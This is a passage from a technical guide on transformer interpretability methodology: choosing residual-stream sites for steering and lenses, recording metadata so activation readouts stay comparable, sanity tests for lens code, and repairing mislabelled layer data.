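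The mismatch between visibility and effect is better supported for particular sites than as a general rule. Across the six kinds of site, visibility and effect had a rank correlation of −0.43, but random rankings of six items give a correlation at least that far from zero about 40 percent of the time. The lens also counts words from a fixed list, so it picks up explicit insults more readily than subtler toxicity. The failure at the attention input is more useful for planning an intervention, because it shows that the best site in one model can be nearly useless in another.

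Sinii and colleagues trained a steering vector for each block output of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and found that most layers gave similar results, but two did much worse. Without steering, the model averaged 14.3 percent on the six benchmarks.

| Vector added to the output of block | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 22 | 35.5% |
| 23 | 20.9% |
| 24 | 21.1% |
| 25 | 38.2% |

To find the cause of the performance loss, new vectors were trained at successive points between the MLPs of blocks 24 and 25. Placing the vector just after block 25's input norm largely restored performance. The vector therefore lost its effect when it had to pass through the norm, not because block 24's output was too early or too late for steering.

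Uneven gains could explain this. To shift one coordinate of attention's input by $t$, a vector added to the stream needs a size of roughly $t\rho/g$ in that coordinate, where $\rho$ is the stream's RMS and $g$ is the gain. If the RMS is 10 and the gain is 0.05, a shift of 1 requires an addition of 200, which stays in the stream and can disrupt every later sublayer. A vector added after the norm needs a size of only 1 and reaches only the attention sublayer. Measuring the gains of block 25's input norm would show whether they are small in the coordinates that matter.

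The size of the gap also depends on how the model generates text. The scores above come from sampling, where the model picks each token at random according to its probabilities. When the model always chose the most likely token, the vectors at blocks 23 and 24 reached 31.4 and 33.4 percent, while their neighbours reached 37.1 and 40.8 percent. Llama-3.1-8B had no comparable dip at these layers.

### How much the choice matters

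The choice of site can matter very little or a great deal, depending on the task. In GPT-2, normalising the states lowered the best grammar probe's score by 0.14 percentage points, a smaller difference than a researcher should expect to measure reliably with one probe per state. In Qwen2.5-Math, steering at the output of block 24 instead of block 25 lowered the score by 17 points, although the drop affected only two of the model's 28 layers.

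A researcher can track a prediction through depth at any one residual stream site, but needs resid_mid or the sublayer outputs to divide a change between attention and the MLP. The best site is hardest to predict for steering. A readout can suggest candidates, but the researcher has to try the intervention at several of them and repeat the test for each new model.

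## What should be recorded and checked so that readouts stay comparable?

An array labelled "layer 20" in an old file may hold a block's input or its output, and a researcher may be unable to tell which because both have the same shape and similar values. According to a comment in TransformerLens's source code, keeping track of indexes and dimensions is the biggest source of bugs in that code. Saving a few lines of text with the vectors prevents most such mistakes, and some quick tests catch others.

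### A minimum record

| Field | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| Model and revision | comparing a base model with a fine-tuned version by accident |
| Library and version | taking the first prompt for the whole batch after a block's return type changes |
| Module, and whether the vector is its input or output | mistaking a block's input for its output, or a sublayer output for the stream |
| First layer index, and what it holds | shifting every label by one block |
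| Norms already applied | normalising a state twice or not at all |
| Prompt and token positions | comparing vectors from different tokens |
| Number format of the run and of the saved file | treating rounding differences as changes in the model |
| Lens file, with the model, source site and target site of the fit | leaving out a block or counting it twice |

For a logit-lens run on GPT-2 Small, the record could look like this:

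```
model         gpt2, revision e7da7f2 (12 blocks, width 768)
software      PyTorch 2.5.1, Transformers 5.13.0
site          output of transformer.h[i] (blocks.{i}.hook_resid_post)
layer index   i runs from 0 to 11; i = 7 is the stream after 8 blocks
saved norm    none, including at i = 11
lens          transformer.ln_f, then lm_head, once for every i
prompt        "The capital of France is", no start token, no padding
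position      4, counting from 0 (the token " is")
format        float32 for the weights, the run and the saved file
saved array   12 x 768 (blocks x coordinates)
lens file     none
```

The layer index line gives the layer both as an index and as a number of completed blocks, so readers don't need to know the library's convention. The name in brackets on the site line is TransformerLens' name for the site. As TransformerLens' *The Hook System* explains, each of these names belongs to a module that passes its input on unchanged at a fixed position in the model, so the name identifies both the layer and the site.

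Neuronpedia uses these names for its sparse autoencoders. A layer number alone wouldn't be enough, because for GPT-2 Small, Bloom's set reads block inputs while a set from OpenAI reads block outputs, such as `blocks.10.hook_resid_post`. The page for the OpenAI set also lists a context size of 64 tokens for the autoencoder but 128-token prompts for the displayed examples. If the training texts stopped at 64 tokens, half the positions in those examples are outside the range the autoencoder was trained on.

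### Good disclosure in practice

In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) ask how much a model's internal states help to detect wrong answers when a classifier already has the output text and probabilities. They chose in advance to read the states at 0.7 of the model's depth. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has 28 blocks, and 0.7 × 28 is 19.6, so the fraction alone could mean the state after 19 blocks or after 20. Their appendix identifies the site both as the output of block 19, counting from zero, and as `hidden_states[20]`, so a reader who misreads one description can catch the mistake by comparing it with the other.

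They are just as specific about token positions. For multiple-choice questions, they read the vector at the answer letter, after the model has produced the letter and taken it in as input. *Silent Dissent* reads the vector at the last token of the prompt, from which the model predicts the start of its answer. Both could be described as "the state at the answer", but a logit lens at the last block would show whatever follows the answer in the first case and the answer in the second.

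Li and colleagues ran an 8-bit version of the model and saved its vectors as 32-bit numbers. Someone with only the saved file might take these for full-precision activations, so the record should include both formats. Coarse formats can also create ties between token scores. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the available numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. Scores of 20.00 and 20.05 both become 20, and the order of the two tokens then depends on how the software breaks ties.

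The model a lens came from should also be recorded. *Silent Dissent* uses J-lenses hosted by Neuronpedia for three of its four models and lists the files and their revision in a supplement. The hosted lens for the fourth, Gemma-4-E4B-it, came from the base model, so *Silent Dissent* fits a new lens on the instruction-tuned model and keeps the hosted one as a secondary readout. The two versions of the model have the same blocks and width, so the difference could have been detected only from the model's name.

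*Silent Dissent* also specifies that it numbers layers from 0. The numbering matters because the paper averages its readouts over narrow bands of layers. The band for Qwen3.6-27B runs from layer 52 to layer 55, so counting from 1 instead would replace one of its four layers.

### Metadata inside lens files

Metadata are safest inside the lens file, where they stay with the matrices. Each file in *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* contains the model's name, the target layer, the number of skipped positions, the dataset and the version of the fitting code. The collection includes a lens for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has four streams per token. The lens matrices are 4096 coordinates wide, the width of a single stream, so the lens must read either one stream or some merged version. For models like this, the metadata should also state which.

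The *Qwen3-8B Jacobian Lens (jlens)* card comes with a separate metadata file that it describes as "required for correct apply". The card gives the site as the decoder block's output, taken as element 0 of a tuple. It lists the PyTorch version but not the Transformers version, which determines whether the block returns a tuple. The fitting code may handle both cases, but the card doesn't specify whether it does. The card notes that its sample readouts come from a pilot lens fitted on 100 prompts, while the uploaded lens uses 1,000, so anyone who repeats the samples with the uploaded file should expect slightly different numbers.

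*jspace-lenses* lists eight metadata fields for its "self-describing" files, but none gives the source site, target layer or model revision. Even a full set of fields can mislead if the target layer is a negative number. Another collection on Hugging Face, also titled *jacobian-lens*, publishes its fitting code and notes that Neuronpedia's lenses use a target layer of −1. That refers to the raw output of the last block, whereas `hidden_states[-1]` in Transformers is the normalised copy.

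The older tuned-lens files were meant to identify the model by a hash, a short code computed from its unembedding matrix. Tuned Lens' *tuned_lens.nn.unembed* documents a function for computing it. Many of the published hashes were faulty. In *Remove broken unembeding hashes*, the Hugging Face user levmckinney edited the metadata of 28 lenses, after which only six had a hash. Half of the 28 have no model revision. The GPT-2 lens does have one, which the example record above uses. None of the 28 has a field for the activation site.

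Two of the six remaining hashes are identical, those for LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA. Either the fine-tuning left the unembedding unchanged or one of the entries is wrong. In both cases, the hash doesn't distinguish the two models, so checking it would not have prevented the mix-up that *Silent Dissent* avoided with Gemma.

### Tests that need one run or less

The cheapest tests run automatically. When nnterp loads a model, according to Dumas, it checks that:

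- modules return arrays of the expected shape
- attention probabilities add up to 1
- interventions change the model's output
- skipping layers preserves the causal order of the computation

An array that has lost its batch axis, as happened in old code after Transformers 4.54, fails the first test. But stream states, normalised copies and sublayer outputs all have the same shape, and changing any of them affects the model's output, so the tests can't show whether a researcher has picked the right one.

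Dumas describes the tests as sanity checks, not formal guarantees, and warns that subtle errors in identifying modules may persist. According to nnterp's *Model Validation & Testing*, the attention test runs only if the user turns on access to attention probabilities, and the library skips some other tests if the user delays loading the weights. If a user has a version of NNsight or Transformers that the library's developers haven't tested, the library displays a warning, and the user can then run the full set of tests manually.

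The next test needs only one run of the model, in which the logit lens at the output of the last block must reproduce the model's own logits. *JLence*, an independent implementation of the J-lens, reports a maximum difference of exactly 0.0 between the two on four models from the Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families. Anthropic's *jacobian-lens* code returns both the model's logits and the lens's, so they are easy to compare.

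This test catches a missing norm, a doubled norm and a wrong unembedding. It also catches a series of vectors read at block inputs instead of block outputs, because the last vector in such a series has not yet passed through the final block.

The comparison should cover the scores as well as the top token. Gemma 2 passes its final scores through the function $30\tanh(x/30)$, which keeps them between −30 and 30 without changing their order. A lens that omits this step still ranks every token correctly, but it would show scores of 30 and 24, a lead of 6, where the model has 22.8 and 19.9, a lead of 2.9.

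The test can't detect a wrong site at earlier layers, so a script could read block inputs everywhere except at the last point and still pass. The test can also fail when the site is right. In a follow-up experiment by Li and colleagues, all 870 test sentences produced infinite or undefined values in the final states and output scores, but the block 19 states that the researchers needed were normal. For the two sentences they examined with hooks, the fault arose inside the last block.

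A single run with hooks on both sides of each block boundary can test whether the output of block $l$ equals the input of block $l+1$. The test fails if a hook captures a mid-block state or, in most software, a sublayer output. It does not detect a block output mislabeled as the next block's input, or the reverse, because the two vectors are equal.

vLLM's Llama blocks are an exception that could mislead someone, because they pass the stream to the next block in two parts. Element 0, the MLP output, is the same on both sides of the boundary and so passes the test. A researcher can detect this by adding up the parts of a block, since resid_pre, attn_out and mlp_out must sum to resid_post. For Gemma 2, the sum has to use the sublayer outputs after their extra norms.

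### Tests for a J-lens

The tests so far never use a J-lens's matrices. One that does checks that the matrix for the target state is the identity.

Some code gives the identity times a constant instead. *JLence* averages over all pairs of a source position and an equal or later target position. A sequence of $S$ tokens has $S(S+1)/2$ such pairs. When source and target are the same state, only the $S$ pairs with equal positions contribute an identity matrix, and the others contribute zero. The average is the identity multiplied by

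$$\frac{S}{S(S+1)/2}=\frac{2}{S+1},$$

or about 0.03 for 64 tokens. *JLence* confirms this value exactly, and the final norm removes the constant from the readout.

The identity test fails if the source is a block's input and the target is a block's output, since a block lies between them. It passes if both are inputs, even if they are labelled as outputs. The test is uninformative for *The Jacobian lens*, where the last matrix is set to the identity rather than calculated. It could supply some of the missing metadata for the lens in *jspace-lenses*, which has 28 matrices for a 28-block model. If the last matrix is close to the identity, the source and target use the same site. The match would be approximate because the project estimates its matrices from random projections.

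Two other tests can pass at the wrong site. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports both as evidence that its code is correct. One sets $J$ to the identity and compares the result with the logit lens. Both lenses receive the same vector, so they agree whatever that vector is. The test does confirm that the two readouts share the same final steps.

The other test uses finite differences. The researcher nudges the source state slightly, measures how the target moves and compares this with the matrix's prediction. In the linear toy model for fitted lenses, block 2 adds A's coordinate to B's, and block 3 doubles B's. Suppose someone fits the matrix at the input of block 2 but saves it as the matrix for the output. Nudging the input from (3, 1) to (3.1, 1) moves the final state from (3, 8) to (3.1, 8.2), and the matrix predicts this change correctly:

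$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\2&2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.1\\0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.1\\0.2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The test passes because the nudge and the matrix use the same wrong site. But a user who trusts the label and applies the matrix to the output of block 2 counts that block's effect twice. To catch this, separate code should apply the nudge at the site named in the label. Adding 0.1 to A at the output of block 2 changes the final state by (0.1, 0), which doesn't match the prediction.

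Finite differences can also fail for reasons unrelated to the site. *JLence* reports that, with 32-bit numbers, the error on Gemma-2-9B was 33 percent for a step of 0.001, 7 percent for 0.01 and 0.5 percent for 0.1. Small steps require subtracting two large, nearly equal numbers, which magnifies rounding errors. The GPT-2 replication avoided this by using 64-bit numbers.

Comparing the fitting code with trusted code is more informative about the site. *Silent Dissent* fits its Gemma lens with its own version of Anthropic's estimator, which agrees with the original to within $10^{-8}$ on a shared model. If both programs receive the same prompts, the comparison contains no sampling noise, so a difference in site should be obvious. The test covers only the fitting code, so a separate script that later feeds vectors into the lens could still take them from the wrong site.

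Refitting a published lens and comparing the matrices is the test that takes the most compute. *The Jacobian lens* reports that fitting a lens for Qwen3.5-0.8B on 100 prompts took about 11 hours on a laptop. For the much larger Inkling, each half of the fit took 18.6 hours on a machine with eight GPUs. In *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training*, using the wrong site lowered the cosine only to 0.96, so a researcher has to match the whole recipe and measure the sampling noise to detect a site mismatch.

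*Inkling J-space lens (n=250, all-layer)* publishes two lenses fitted on separate sets of 125 prompts, along with the merged lens, which makes the noise easier to measure. Because sampling error falls with the square root of the number of prompts, two independent 250-prompt lenses should differ by about 70 percent as much as the two 125-prompt lenses do.

The card reports a CKA similarity of 0.997 between the halves. CKA compares how vectors are arranged relative to one another and ignores any rotation they share, so this figure can't serve as a threshold for a cosine between matrices. A user would need to compute the cosine from the two files, preferably after subtracting the identity from both.

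### Shared names across engines

These tests would be easier to share if every tool used the same names for the sites. *Introducing* (Lin, 2026) presents interp-engine, an open-source library that Neuronpedia released in August 2026. The library has 34 standard hook points for architectures from GPT-2 to Gemma 4, including models with several residual streams. A diagram for each major architecture shows where each point lies and how the library derives it, and users can view two architectures side by side.

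Neuronpedia compared the library's outputs on more than 50 models with those of other interpretability engines and of Transformers. It found incorrect outputs in several other engines and helped fix them. It publishes the scripts so users can repeat the comparisons when a library changes. In one demonstration, a J-lens run on DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave the same outputs as Transformers and ran about seven times faster.

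Agreement between engines is stronger evidence when their code is independent. IBM's *vLLM.hook*, a plugin for reading and steering models in vLLM, reports that its states for all tokens are numerically equivalent to those from vLLM's own extraction feature. Both run inside vLLM, so they would share any error in vLLM's implementation of the model. interp-engine also runs on vLLM by default, but comparing its states with those from Transformers can reveal such an error.

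Even with a common set of names, a researcher who requests resid_pre but wanted resid_post will get the same wrong vector from every engine. Adopting common names also doesn't correct the labels in existing files, which follow whatever convention their creators used.

### Repairing old results

The first step is to find out which site the old script read. If the prompt and model revision were recorded, the researcher can run the model once with hooks on both sides of a block and see which vector matches the saved one. Sometimes the file alone is enough, because two identical vectors under neighbouring labels suggest that the script took one block's output and the next block's input.

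If every label is off by the same number of blocks, only the labels need to change. Suppose a researcher saved the first eight ranks of " road" in the chicken joke, from 4442 to 387, and labelled them as the outputs of blocks 0 to 7, although they came from the inputs. The correct labels are the stream after 0 to 7 blocks. The state after all eight blocks is missing, but a logit lens there would give the model's own prediction, so the researcher can get the last rank, which is 6, from the model's output scores if they were saved. Onset layers and relative depths calculated from the old labels also need to be corrected.

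With a fitted lens, the researcher must also decode the saved vectors again, using the matrices for the site they came from. This doesn't require running the model again unless the file contains only the decoded words.

A last layer saved after normalisation can also be repaired. Applying only the unembedding to the saved vector gives the readout. Dividing each coordinate of the vector by its gain recovers the direction of the raw state, but not its length. In the earlier example with gains of 1 and 1.4, the final state (3, 2) became about (1.18, 1.10). Dividing by the gains gives (1.18, 0.78), which has the original ratio of 3 to 2. Because the length is lost, the researcher has to read this layer again or drop it from any plot of vector lengths. If only a doubly normalised readout was saved, the model's saved output scores can replace it.

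A series that mixes block inputs and outputs usually has to be rerun. If a script saved the outputs of blocks 0 to 4 and then the inputs of blocks 5 to 7, it recorded the states after 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 6 and 7 blocks, so the researcher can delete the duplicate and relabel the rest. If it saved the inputs of blocks 0 to 4 and then the outputs of blocks 5 to 7, it skipped the state after five blocks, and relabelling can't recover it. When the researcher can't tell from the script where it switched, rerunning every layer at one site is safer than reconstructing the series.

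A new run is also needed for prompts that the script never saved, such as the seven out of eight that `output[0]` discards in newer versions of Transformers. The corrected file should keep the old labels next to the new ones, because existing papers and notes use the old numbering.
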